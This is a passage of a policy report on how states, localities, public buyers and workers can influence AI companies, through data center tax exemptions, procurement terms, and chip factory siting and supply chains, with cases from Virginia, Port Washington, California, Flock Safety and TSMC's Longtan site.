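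The full tax would add about 5% to what the company spends on the site over the 15 years, but it is larger relative to profits. *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak 2026), a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, cites a model of a $1 billion site with $33 million in annual profits. At average state and local rates, the site would pay $58.3 million in sales tax in the first year and $9.7 million, or 29% of its profits, each year after that. Cutting-edge sites may also replace servers within three years, which would raise the $126 million in the 15-year example to $210 million.

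Walczak doesn't consider the exemption a subsidy. Economists generally think a sales tax should fall on what households buy, because taxing a business's equipment hides extra tax in its prices. Most states exempt factory machinery automatically for this reason, but only New York and West Virginia do the same for all data centers' equipment. Critics reply that states often don't tax cloud services either, so the public never collects the tax. Walczak has a good point about equal treatment, but the agreements that data centers must sign, which he considers an unfair burden, also let a state set conditions.

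### What the programs cost

Virginia publishes detailed figures on its data center tax exemption, although operators supply them and the state doesn't check them. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), the exemption saved operators $1.29 billion in fiscal year 2024 and $1.94 billion in 2025. Operators reported 1,610 net new jobs in 2025, so the exemption cost about $1.2 million per new job, though it also supported construction work and existing jobs.

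Most of the other figures in the table come from a July 2026 release by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks and criticizes business subsidies. AutoInformed republished the release. The earlier Texas forecast is from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026), and the Illinois figures are from Bloomberg Government.

| State | Recent annual cost | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion (2026, projected) | about $330 million, the previous estimate for 2026 |
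| Virginia | $1.94 billion (2025) | $1.29 billion (2024) |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion (2025) | $555 million (2024) |
| Texas | $1.3 billion (2026, projected) | $130 million, the 2023 forecast for 2025 |
| Illinois | $370 million | $10 million, four years earlier |

Forecasters missed by so much because most of these exemptions have no cap, and companies decide how many servers to buy under the state's rules. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana alone will get $3.3 billion in tax breaks, according to *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion* (Angelo, 2026). That is more than any ordinary sales tax on $10 billion of purchases, so the estimate must include later purchases or other taxes.

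### Who collects the revenue

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, shows what supporters hope for. According to Walczak, data centers there provide almost 45% of county revenue from 3% of the land and need few public services, which lets a county spend more while keeping homeowners' tax rates down. In Kentucky, many counties tax electricity at 3% to fund schools. A tax lawyer cited in Leddy (2026), *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives*, calculated that a 650 MW data center could more than double spending per student in one of the state's smallest districts.

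The state usually gives up most of the sales tax, while the county collects the property tax. Under Virginia's model, the investments of 2024 and 2025 would bring in $3.6 billion for local governments over five years but only $1.7 billion for the state, so a Loudoun supervisor and a state senator can reach opposite conclusions about the same exemption. Georgia's local governments have more reason to complain, since Good Jobs First says they will lose $1.1 billion in 2026 through exemptions that the state awards.

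Few counties can expect to become another Loudoun, whose data center cluster grew up around early internet companies such as AOL before Virginia had a tax exemption. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) reviews research finding that a first large data center raises a county's private employment by 3.5% to 5%, but that the benefits are weaker or negligible in rural counties.

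### Would the data centers have come anyway?

Virginia's legislative auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. The state still uses that figure, and the case for the exemption depends on it.

The state's model projects that the investments of 2024 and 2025 will produce $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years, or $2.1 billion after subtracting the $3.2 billion exemption. Without the exemption, Virginia would have collected the $3.2 billion as well, but it would have lost the taxes from any investment that didn't come.

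| Share that would have come without the exemption | Revenue without the exemption | Difference from $2.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (JLARC's estimate) | $0.9 billion | –$1.3 billion |
| 25% | $2.1 billion | about zero |
| 50% | $4.3 billion | +$2.2 billion |

So the exemption pays for itself only if at least three quarters of the investment depended on it. The model also leaves out local tax breaks and assumes that the exemption helped save existing jobs, and both choices make the exemption look better.

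Economists who study other incentives find much smaller effects. Nathan Jensen (2018) examined a Texas program that cut school property taxes for large investors and estimated that 85% to 90% of the projects would have come to Texas anyway. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar (2020) reviewed state and local incentives and found some direct job gains from attracting a company but no strong evidence of wider local growth.

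These findings can be consistent with JLARC's. A data center spends most of its money on equipment that it soon replaces, so a sales tax costs it more than it would cost a factory whose machines last for decades. Many of the Texas projects were energy projects that needed the state's wind, oil or gas, whereas a data center can be built in any state with power and fiber. If nearly every state offers an exemption, none gains much advantage from it, but a state that drops it may lose projects. The exemption can then have a large effect on where in the United States companies build but little effect on how much they build.

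Power may also have become more important since 2019. Ma's review puts electricity first among the things developers look for and lists taxes well down, alongside land prices and permits. A company may use state taxes to narrow its list of states, then choose a county because a high-voltage line crosses it. In that case the county's abatement pays for a choice the company had already made. Power 107's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks* reports that in early 2026 Microsoft declined property-tax abatements in St. Joseph County, Indiana, and pledged not to seek local tax breaks, which suggests that it can manage without them.

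### Port Washington votes on tax districts

In 2025 the city of Port Washington, Wisconsin, created a tax increment district for a $15 billion campus that the developer Vantage is building for Oracle and OpenAI. Vantage pays about $175 million for infrastructure, and the district repays the company from the campus's property taxes. The city says no other taxpayer's money is involved. *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy* (Schulz, 2026) reports that Great Lakes Neighbors United, a residents' group, said repayments and interest would total more than $458 million over 18 years.

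Port Washington residents gathered more than 1,000 signatures for their own ordinance (Duran, 2026, *Port Washington residents approve referendum requiring TID vetting*). It requires a public vote before the city creates any tax incremental district (TID) with a starting property value or project costs above $10 million. On April 7, 2026, 66% of voters approved it.

Both sides sued, and Judge Adam Gerol dismissed both cases. In September he threw out the residents' suit against the existing district. In October he rejected business groups' challenge to the new ordinance. The groups say the ordinance will drive away housing and employers, and they may appeal. *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power* (Schulz, 2026) gives both sides' reactions. The ordinance covers only future districts, so the campus keeps its subsidy and construction continues.

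The vote lets residents veto public money, but the next AI developer may not need it. Vantage's $175 million is a little over 1% of the project's cost. A housing developer who can't pay for roads and sewers in advance would probably find the same veto much harder to get around.

### Confidentiality agreements

Companies looking for land have an ordinary reason for secrecy: sellers raise their prices when they learn who is buying. Secrecy is harder to defend when officials are giving away tax revenue. In Scioto County, Ohio, commissioners bound by nondisclosure agreements approved tax abatements, without a cost-benefit analysis, for a developer working on a Google data center, according to the campaign group Food & Water Watch's *What Do We Lose When Our Leaders Give Handouts to Data Centers?* (2026).

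States can also withhold details of their tax breaks. Virginia's law forbids its agencies to publish figures that could identify a company, so taxpayers see only totals. But JLARC found that five companies received 82% of the benefit, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group. Fourteen states don't publish the full annual cost of their data center tax breaks. In Wisconsin the public learned the likely cost because a state senator asked the legislature's budget office for it. Four planned projects would cost the state $1.5 billion during construction and $269 million a year afterwards.

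Public records laws help, but often too late. In November 2026 a judge found that Port Washington had broken Wisconsin's law in handling a neighbor's request for documents about the data center campus, Calvi (2026) reported in *Port Washington data center*. The neighbor won damages, according to Gaul (2026) in *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*, but by then construction had started. A ban on nondisclosure agreements would work earlier. Minnesota lawmakers proposed one in 2026 for subsidized projects. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, wants to stop state and local agencies from signing any nondisclosure agreement about a data center, according to Robinson (2026) in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*. His plan needs the legislature's approval.

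### Repeals, pauses and a new tax

Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict the subsidies, and CBPP counts eight states that passed one. Only Maine fully repealed its subsidies. In North Carolina, legislators rewrote a repeal bill to end a tax exemption for solar energy instead.

| State | What changed in 2026 | Who pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Repealed its incentives | Sites opening from August 1 |
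| Arizona | Froze new exemptions for three years | New applicants |
| Ohio | Governor paused the exemption in May | New applicants |
| Illinois | Governor paused new agreements from July 1 | New applicants |
| Washington | Ended the exemption for replacement servers from July 1 | Existing operators |
| Virginia | Kept the exemption but taxed data centers' electricity | New and existing operators |

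Governors can lift their pauses as easily as they imposed them. A bipartisan bill to end Ohio's exemption for new sites had its first hearing in November but is unlikely to pass, according to The Columbus Focal's *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026). Pennsylvania's House voted in June to revoke that state's exemption, but the Senate must also approve the change. In Texas, where the legislature had no regular session in 2026, Governor Greg Abbott has pledged to seek repeal in 2027, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation.

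The hardest fight was in Virginia, where state senators held up the budget until the final week to try to repeal the exemption. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire* reports that they settled for a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity. By Epoch AI's cost figures, the $1 billion site in the example would draw about 33 MW, so at full power it would pay about $3.2 million a year, or $48 million over 15 years. Virginia therefore took back roughly 40% of the exemption's value while keeping its promise to leave the exemption in place until 2035.

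### What withdrawing a subsidy does

Most of the 2026 changes are too recent to show whether companies will build elsewhere. California, which has the longest record, taxes data center equipment in full. Among the seven leading states, it has 11.7% of existing data centers but only 3.7% of planned ones. Walczak thinks the tax is part of the reason, while accepting that California is expensive in other ways. Kentucky offers some evidence that a state can still attract developers despite a tax. It exempts equipment but charges data centers a 6% sales tax on electricity, and dozens of developers are still coming.

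The effect probably depends on which subsidy a government withdraws. If a county refuses an abatement, a large company will often pay the tax and build anyway, since a few months' delay can cost it more. If a state taxes the first purchase of servers, it may lose projects to neighbors that have both an exemption and spare power. A tax on replacement servers or electricity is the most likely to change the terms for companies without making them move, because it applies to data centers that already exist. It would mainly raise money, though it would also give operators a reason to keep old servers longer and perhaps to build their next site in another state.

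States can also keep the exemption and attach conditions, but then they have to enforce those conditions. Texas has audited only 20 of the 138 data centers that qualified for its exemption, and six of them were out of compliance, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*.

A state that acts alone risks losing projects to its neighbors. If every state with a general sales tax applied it to the equipment, companies would have few ways to avoid it besides building in the five states without one, which include Oregon. Even then, the tax would add only about 5% to the cost of a site like the one in the example, which is unlikely to stop a company that is already paying extra to get power sooner.

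## Can public buyers change what AI companies do?

Governments are also customers of AI companies. Subsidies may influence where a company builds, but a purchase contract can set terms for what the company sells and sometimes for how it behaves. A city that doesn't like the terms can decline to buy, which carries much less legal risk than refusing a rezoning. How much a refusal matters to the company depends mostly on how much of its income comes from governments.

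### How a public body buys AI

A large purchase usually starts with a tender, a public request for offers that lists what the buyer needs and how it will score the bids. Buyers have the most bargaining power at this point because vendors are still competing. School systems and public universities follow similar rules, and their own boards approve the larger contracts. For a small purchase, staff can often skip the tender and accept the vendor's standard terms.

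Many buyers use a contract that a larger government has already negotiated. The California Department of Technology's *California Expands AI Access Across State Government Through Anthropic Partnership* (2026) announced that state departments can buy Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at a 50% discount. Cities and counties get the same price, plus free training and technical help. A small town could hardly get that price alone, but under the shared contract it probably has little chance to add its own conditions.

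A public body can also get a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or inside another firm's software, such as a chatbot for a housing department. The public body's contract is then with the reseller. The reseller can promise to protect the city's records on its own servers, but it can't make promises about how OpenAI or Anthropic will train the next model.

After signing, the buyer can check only what the contract allows. An audit clause might give it access to usage logs, test results or security reports. The next good chance to change the terms is at renewal, and the Federation of American Scientists, which wants states to adopt standard AI clauses, notes that some contracts last a decade or more.

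### Which terms reach the developer?

Most clauses in an AI contract cover the product and the buyer's data. A clause governs the developer's conduct if it applies to what the company does for other customers or before it sells anything.

| Possible clause | What it covers |
|---|---|
| No training on the city's records | The buyer's data |
| Accuracy tests on the city's own cases | The product |
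| Notice of serious safety incidents anywhere in the company | The developer's conduct |
| Independent audits of how the company tests new models | The developer's conduct |
| A right to cancel if the company weakens its published safety policy | The developer's conduct |

The last three do little in a reseller's contract unless the developer also agrees to them. Federal law may also limit them. In 1986 the US Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. The court held that the state was really regulating labor relations, which federal law already covered. Federal law covers AI safety far less thoroughly, so a similar rule for AI vendors might survive, but a state that adopted one would probably face a lawsuit.

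### The GovAI Coalition's questions

San José, California, asked AI vendors about privacy and data use and found them reluctant to answer, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. In November 2023 the city brought together about 50 government agencies with the same problem. The resulting GovAI Coalition published templates the following March, including standard contract clauses and the AI FactSheet, a form that vendors fill in during a purchase (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, and San José's council voted to turn it into an independent nonprofit (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*).

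The clauses bind a vendor that signs them, but the FactSheet is voluntary, and vendors can say as little as they like in answer to its 23 open questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who sell or buy these systems. For training data, 22 FactSheets got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images." Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. Vendors did better at explaining what their products were for.

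The coalition publishes many of the completed forms, so vendors treat them partly as advertising and worry that competitors will read them. Many vendors also couldn't have answered fully, because they build on a model that another company trained and don't know what went into it. A city that asks a small software firm about a frontier model's training data will learn little, because the company that trained the model isn't taking part.

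Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to use the form to start a conversation and to add independent audits or trials. Hundreds of vendors have used the FactSheet, so San José's effort has produced more disclosure than the city could get on its own in 2023. But the study measured what vendors disclosed, so it can't show whether any of them changed how they build or test their products.

### California's purchasing order

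On March 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which calls public purchasing "one of the most powerful tools" governments have to shape markets. The order gave two departments 120 days to recommend new vendor certifications in which companies would explain their safeguards against the spread of illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights.

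Another part of the order comes closer to governing companies' conduct. It calls for ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that courts have found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Under such a rule, a company could lose all its state business because of how it treated one customer.

A commentary in Bloomberg Government, *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, said the order had finally given AI guardrails "teeth." The law firm Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the order lacks the force of law and doesn't tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts. The order's recommendations were due by July 28. Newsom's list of the state's AI measures that September described the March order only as an instruction to officials and didn't mention any finished certifications. There is no public evidence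 yet that a vendor changed a policy because of the order.

In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requested advice on placing independent auditors inside the labs of large frontier developers and on requiring a "kill switch" for their models. The state would impose these rules by law, so they would bind even a developer that had never sold California anything.

Other states mostly regulate their own agencies. Connecticut's 2023 law requires agencies to check AI systems for unlawful discrimination, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends Colorado's practice of reviewing riskier purchases more closely. Rules like these can keep a bad product out of an agency, but they change what a vendor does only if it would rather improve the product than lose the sale.

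### Flock Safety's cameras

Cancellations by local governments helped change one AI vendor, Atlanta-based Flock Safety. It sells cameras that record the license plates of passing cars, and police departments can search each other's data. Police credit the cameras with finding missing people and violent suspects. Opponents object to the mass surveillance and fear that immigration agents will use the data.

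In February 2026 the council of Mountain View, California, voted unanimously to end its contract for Flock cameras after learning that federal agencies had seen the city's data without authorization, according to the Mayors Innovation Project's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026). Dunwoody, Georgia, kept its Flock cameras.

That August, Flock announced changes for all its police customers (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). The company cut the standard time for keeping data from 30 days to seven. Officers must give a case number for each search except in emergencies, and every department must use software that flags abnormal searches. A city can also block outside searches by type of offense, including immigration enforcement. Much of this had been optional, and Flock's chief executive said most of it would become mandatory by January 1.

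Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, which is suing over the cameras, called the changes "window dressing" because police still search without a warrant. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, found that newer terms in Flock's contracts appeared to shift power from cities to the company. A City of Berkeley (2026) document warned that Flock could keep the city's anonymized data forever, even after the contract ended.

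The changes didn't save Flock's business. On December 2 it announced 391 layoffs, and WSB-TV's *Flock lays off 391 employees* (2026) cited an Institute for Justice count of more than 280 police agencies that had canceled or declined to renew. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that the company had about 1,600 employees before it cut 18% of them in October. The two rounds would leave roughly 920, a drop of more than 40%.

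But 280 agencies are only about 6% of the more than 5,000 that Michigan Public reported as customers in February. Flock probably cut so deeply because it had planned for growth. Investors had valued it at $8.4 billion in April, and a company in that position suffers when new customers hesitate, even if most existing ones stay. Flock also faced pressure from newspaper reports of officers tracking former partners and from bills that Republicans in Congress introduced to restrict the cameras.

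Flock depends on local governments in ways that frontier AI developers don't. Police departments are its main customers, and its cameras stand beside roads that towns and states control. Its network also becomes less useful to other departments each time a city leaves. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to businesses and individuals around the world, and their models work just as well for everyone else after a city cancels.

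### What is a large state's business worth?

There is no public total for California's spending on AI models, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The table assumes that every public employee gets a subscription at an invented price of $40 a month, that the government pays half, as under California's deal, and that all the money goes to Anthropic. Employee numbers are rounded.

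| Buyers | Employees | Spending per year | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California state agencies | 250,000 | $60 million | 0.09% |
| All state and local employers in California, including schools | 2.4 million | $576 million | 0.8% |
| All state and local employers in the United States | 20 million | $4.8 billion | 7% |

On these assumptions, California's state agencies would spend about as much with Anthropic each year as the company earns in eight hours. Agencies that used AI heavily for programming or casework could spend ten times as much per person, but the state's share of revenue would still be under 1%. Losing that business would hardly affect how a company trains its models.

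A group as large as the one in the bottom row would matter more, but thousands of governments, many of which disagree about AI, would have to insist on the same terms. The GovAI Coalition's shared clauses are a small step toward that. Public buyers could also ask for things that take the developer little effort, such as reporting serious incidents to the buyers. A company might agree to that to win a well-known customer, but it would not delay a new model for a state contract.

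### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense has far more power than any state, but it couldn't make Anthropic drop two contract terms that restricted the military's use of Claude. The terms barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude. Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he intended to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from doing business with it. He also wanted Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months while the military switched suppliers. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic kept its terms and the Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI instead.

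The department relied on two laws, and courts have disagreed about the results. In late March, federal judge Rita Lin in California blocked the label under one of them, according to ethixbase360's *Compliance Implications of Anthropic’s Dispute with the Pentagon*. In August, the California court found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label 2–1 under the other law, finding "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

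On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

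Anthropic kept growing after it lost federal customers, though it might have grown faster with them. Its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. The Pentagon found another supplier. Because each side could do without the other, neither could force the other to change.

The dispute also affected California's purchasing. Newsom's March order tells the state's information security chief to review any new federal supply-chain label. If the chief finds the label improper, officials must make sure agencies can still buy easily from the labeled company. So a state can offer a market to a developer that keeps limits a national government dislikes. It's unclear whether California meant to do this. The Next Web reported that the state's technology director, Chris Given, said the Pentagon's label "just didn't come up" in the negotiations over Claude.

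### Public pension funds

State and city pension funds can also press AI companies as part owners, since most hold shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. A fund can vote for shareholder proposals or file its own, such as a request for a report on AI risks. But it usually owns well under 1% of a company, most proposals are advisory, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else. In 2024, Apple's shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on its use of AI, although it won more than a third of the vote. Selling the shares has even less direct effect, because another investor buys them and the company loses no money. Trustees must also put retirees' financial interests first, so it is easier for them to press a company about risks that could hurt its value than to ask it to build less.

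## Can anyone below national government reach the chips?

Public buyers and pension funds deal with AI companies at the end of the supply chain. Towns and states have very little power at the start, where companies make the chips. But a chip factory needs land, electricity, water and workers, and the people who control those have sometimes delayed a factory or changed the terms of the project.

### Who controls the supply

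Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, uses them to make processors that Nvidia and other companies design. Reuters' *TSMC affirms commitment to Taiwan with new domestic fab amid overseas expansion* calls TSMC "the dominant producer of advanced semiconductors." The fast memory beside each processor is called high-bandwidth memory.

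| Input | Makers | Governments that control exports |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced printing machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
| Leading AI processors | mainly TSMC | United States, Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

The United States appears in every row because its export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology. Washington can therefore block a sale between two other countries. The Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from sending its most advanced machines to China in 2019. A US state can't require its own export license, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade.

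Buyers also try to secure supplies in advance through long-term contracts, in which a city council has no role. In June 2026, Samsung's managers reviewed such agreements with major customers for high-bandwidth memory, according to Yonhap's *Samsung reviews HBM sales strategy, long-term agreements with key customers* (2026).

### How many planes carry 100,000 processors?

Chips are also hard to stop on the way to a data center because they are small, light and very valuable. Nvidia sells its processors installed in racks, cabinets about as tall as a door. A GB200 rack, announced in 2024, holds 72 processors, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*. It weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kW, TechRadar reported.

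100,000 processors fill about 1,389 racks, which weigh roughly 1,900 tonnes. A large cargo plane carries about 100 to 135 tonnes, so 14 to 19 flights could carry them, not counting the weight of crates. Other racks give different totals. The server maker HPE lists a denser model with up to 136 processors at 4,161 pounds, including coolant. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks weigh nearly two tons, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt*. The table assumes 1.8 tonnes for those.

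| Rack | Processors | Weight | Weight of 100,000 processors | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 72 | 1.36 tonnes | 1,900 tonnes | 14 to 19 |
| HPE's dense model | 136 | 1.89 tonnes | 1,400 tonnes | 11 to 14 |
| Vera Rubin | 72 | 1.8 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes | 19 to 25 |

The 1,389 GB200 racks would draw about 167 MW. By Epoch AI's figures, that much computing hardware costs around $5 billion, or more than $2,500 a kilogram, so a company can easily afford to fly the racks to a different airport if there is trouble at one. Even the racks for the 824 MW now running at Abilene would fit on 70 to 95 planes.

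Local governments could rarely use airports to interfere with shipments, because federal law bars states and cities from regulating air carriers' routes and services. Some racks never pass through an airport. NVIDIA says its supplier Wistron builds AI systems at a plant in Texas, though many of the parts still come from abroad. Vera Rubin's supply chain covers more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries, according to *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026). An assembly plant is therefore much easier to replace than TSMC.

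### Transformers and turbines need road permits

The equipment that powers a data center is much harder to move. A large transformer can weigh 100 to 400 tons. By the NAACP's figure, each of SpaceXAI's turbines at Southaven weighs two and a half times the usual limit for a loaded truck on an interstate highway. A load that heavy needs a permit from each state it crosses, and often from counties or cities for local roads. Federal law generally limits what states can demand of truckers, but it lets states control truck size and weight.

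Opponents of an oil project used those permits as leverage in Idaho and Montana. Around 2010 Imperial Oil, a Canadian company, planned to truck more than 200 huge pieces of equipment along a scenic river road toward the Alberta oil sands. Missoula County and environmental groups sued, and in 2011 a Montana judge halted the shipments, finding the state's environmental review inadequate. Imperial cut the equipment into smaller loads and sent it by interstate. The oil project opened in 2013, and Imperial blamed the transport problems for part of a cost increase of about C$2 billion.

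Later that year the Nez Perce Tribe, whose reservation the road crosses, and a conservation group won an order closing part of it to such loads while the US Forest Service studied their effects. The permits protected the road and added cost, but they didn't stop the oil project.

The same tactic could delay a transformer, which may matter to a company in a hurry. But states normally issue these permits after checking bridges, clearances and traffic, without asking what the equipment is for. A state that refused a transformer because it was going to a data center, while allowing the same load for a hospital, would risk a lawsuit. Many transformers also travel most of the way by rail, which federal law largely prevents states from regulating.

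### Longtan turns away TSMC

Farmers and homeowners in Taiwan did make the world's most important chipmaker change its plans. Taiwan's central government runs the science parks where TSMC builds many of its factories, and it can take private land to expand them. It wanted to expand the park in Longtan, a rural district of the city of Taoyuan, by 158.59 hectares, about 88% of it private. TSMC planned to make chips there at 2 nanometers and below, the most advanced generations. (The number is a name for a generation, and smaller is newer.)

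Residents feared losing their homes and farms to a proposed TSMC site, and the plan would have demolished a primary school with more than 200 pupils. They formed a self-help group and protested near the presidential office in Taipei in September 2023. About 40 people demonstrated in October, holding photos of their ancestral temples. Two weeks later TSMC dropped the site, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's land squeeze pits advanced chips against ancestral temples* (2023).

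No law required TSMC to withdraw. According to Wang's *TSMC ditches Longtan chip fab site*, the government could have continued with the expansion, and residents then asked the park's administrators to cancel it altogether. TSMC probably left because a long fight over land would have delayed a factory it needed on schedule. TSMC could also build elsewhere, as several cities and counties quickly offered to host the factory.

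No single factory clearly replaced Longtan, because TSMC expanded in Tainan and Kaohsiung in the south, and in Chiayi. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) describes plans for more plants in Chiayi, which will do packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory.

TSMC chose Taichung, in central Taiwan, for its newest generation of chips, 1.4 nanometers. It had planned to make 2-nanometer chips there but switched in late 2025, with mass production due in the second half of 2028, according to Asia Business Daily. TrendForce's *TSMC's Taichung 1.4nm P1, P2 Fabs Could Begin Mass Production in 2027* (2026) reports that the site will have four factories and the first should start production in April 2027. So the Longtan protest doesn't seem to have slowed TSMC's most advanced chips, which are now ahead of schedule.

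### Longtan changes its mind

The Taiwanese business site 台灣產經新聞網 reported in August 2026 (*台積電在龍潭居民撤回反對後 將取得兩座1.4奈米晶圓廠用地*) that landowners in Longtan had withdrawn their opposition to two TSMC chip plants after seeing what the company had brought to other regions. One resident reportedly thought the land could only grow tea without TSMC. The American site HotHardware described the local resistance as evaporating.

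That probably overstates it. The tea remark comes from an anonymous source, and the new plan is about a third smaller than the original. Planners first cut it to 89.63 hectares, then raised it to about 104 after two public hearings. Some of the strongest opponents may live outside the new boundary.

The terms have also improved. Taoyuan's government now promises to seek the best possible compensation for landowners and to build a replacement school before the old one moves (黃 2026, *桃市府提「三大配套」助攻 龍科三期半導體旗艦產業深耕桃園*). It also plans wider roads, a new high-voltage substation and more industrial use of reclaimed water.

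The cabinet approved the expansion on December 2, 2026, and the park's administrators aim to start acquiring land by the end of 2028, according to *龍科三期土地擴建拍板 是否進駐台積回應了* from the broadcaster 三立新聞網. The environmental review is under way, according to the same broadcaster's *台積電有望重返龍潭？*, so residents may still be able to object before it ends. The administrators confirmed in May that TSMC had applied to build there, but the company now says only that it is evaluating suitable sites in Taiwan.

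The government's forecast also changed between August and December, from 6,200 jobs and NT$310 billion of output a year to 4,500 jobs and NT$550 billion. Residents who dropped their opposition for the sake of jobs may get fewer than they had heard.

Refusing worked fairly well for the people of Longtan, who kept their land for at least five years and can expect better terms if they lose it. But it did little to limit the supply of AI chips, because other places wanted the factory.

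### Places that want the factory

Most local governments use their powers to attract chip factories. Micron, one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, plans to spend up to $100 billion on factories in Clay, New York, near Syracuse. The state offered up to $5.5 billion in tax credits. Onondaga County's development agency led the environmental review, which gave a local body influence over a chokepoint company's expansion.

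That agency was also one of the project's main supporters. Micron had hoped to start construction in 2024 but didn't break ground until January 2026, after the review ended. Residents could comment on the loss of wetlands and on the factories' demand for water and electricity. Supporters also negotiated benefits, including a $500 million community fund, half of it from Micron. New York mostly used its leverage to bring the factories there and to share the gains.

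Local councils around Eindhoven, where ASML has its headquarters, decide on land and housing. They could slow the company's growth, but their area depends on it for jobs. A national government may also spend heavily to overcome local limits. In 2024, when ASML was considering growing abroad, the Dutch government promised about €2.5 billion for roads, housing, training and the power grid around Eindhoven.

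### Strikes at the memory makers

Workers can affect chip production more directly than residents can, because they run the factories. South Korea is especially important because two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, Samsung and SK Hynix, are based there. In 2024 Samsung's largest union held the company's first strike, though Samsung said production continued as normal. Chip factories are highly automated, so a short strike by some of the staff may not reduce output much.

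The AI boom gave Samsung's workers more to bargain for in 2026 but also divided them. A wage deal paid chip employees up to 100 times more than smartphone staff. About 18,000 workers quit the largest union in protest, and the union lost its majority status on June 4, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). Two rival unions each grew past 20,000 members.

By August, the union for the consumer products division was demanding extra pay worth 1,000 Samsung shares per employee. Samsung defended the pay gap by pointing to the two divisions' different financial results, according to *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026). In November, workers were forming a sixth union, according to Yonhap's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026). A workforce split this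 way will find it harder to stop the chip lines together, and the chip workers, who could stop them, have gained the most from the AI boom.

A smaller group outside Samsung caused more visible trouble in June 2026, when drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete went on strike. Work at Samsung's and SK Hynix's factory construction sites reportedly stalled (Chen 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). Ready-mixed concrete hardens within hours, so builders can't stockpile it or bring it from far away. Chen wrote during the strike, when the danger to production was still a forecast. A strike like this delays future factories but leaves existing ones running.

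Samsung's staff have also objected to where the company builds. *Samsung's Honam semiconductor investment faces union pushback as 80% oppose project* (Fan, 2026) describes a dispute over a planned chip investment in Honam, in southwestern South Korea. Most of Samsung's chip factories are near Seoul. In March 2026, South Korea extended the right to strike to cover some management decisions that affect working conditions, which may strengthen unions in disputes like this one. But workers who oppose a factory in Honam may welcome the same factory near Seoul.

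The workers in these disputes wanted better pay or a say over where they work, not limits on AI. A company can usually meet their demands without making fewer chips.

### People who expose smuggling

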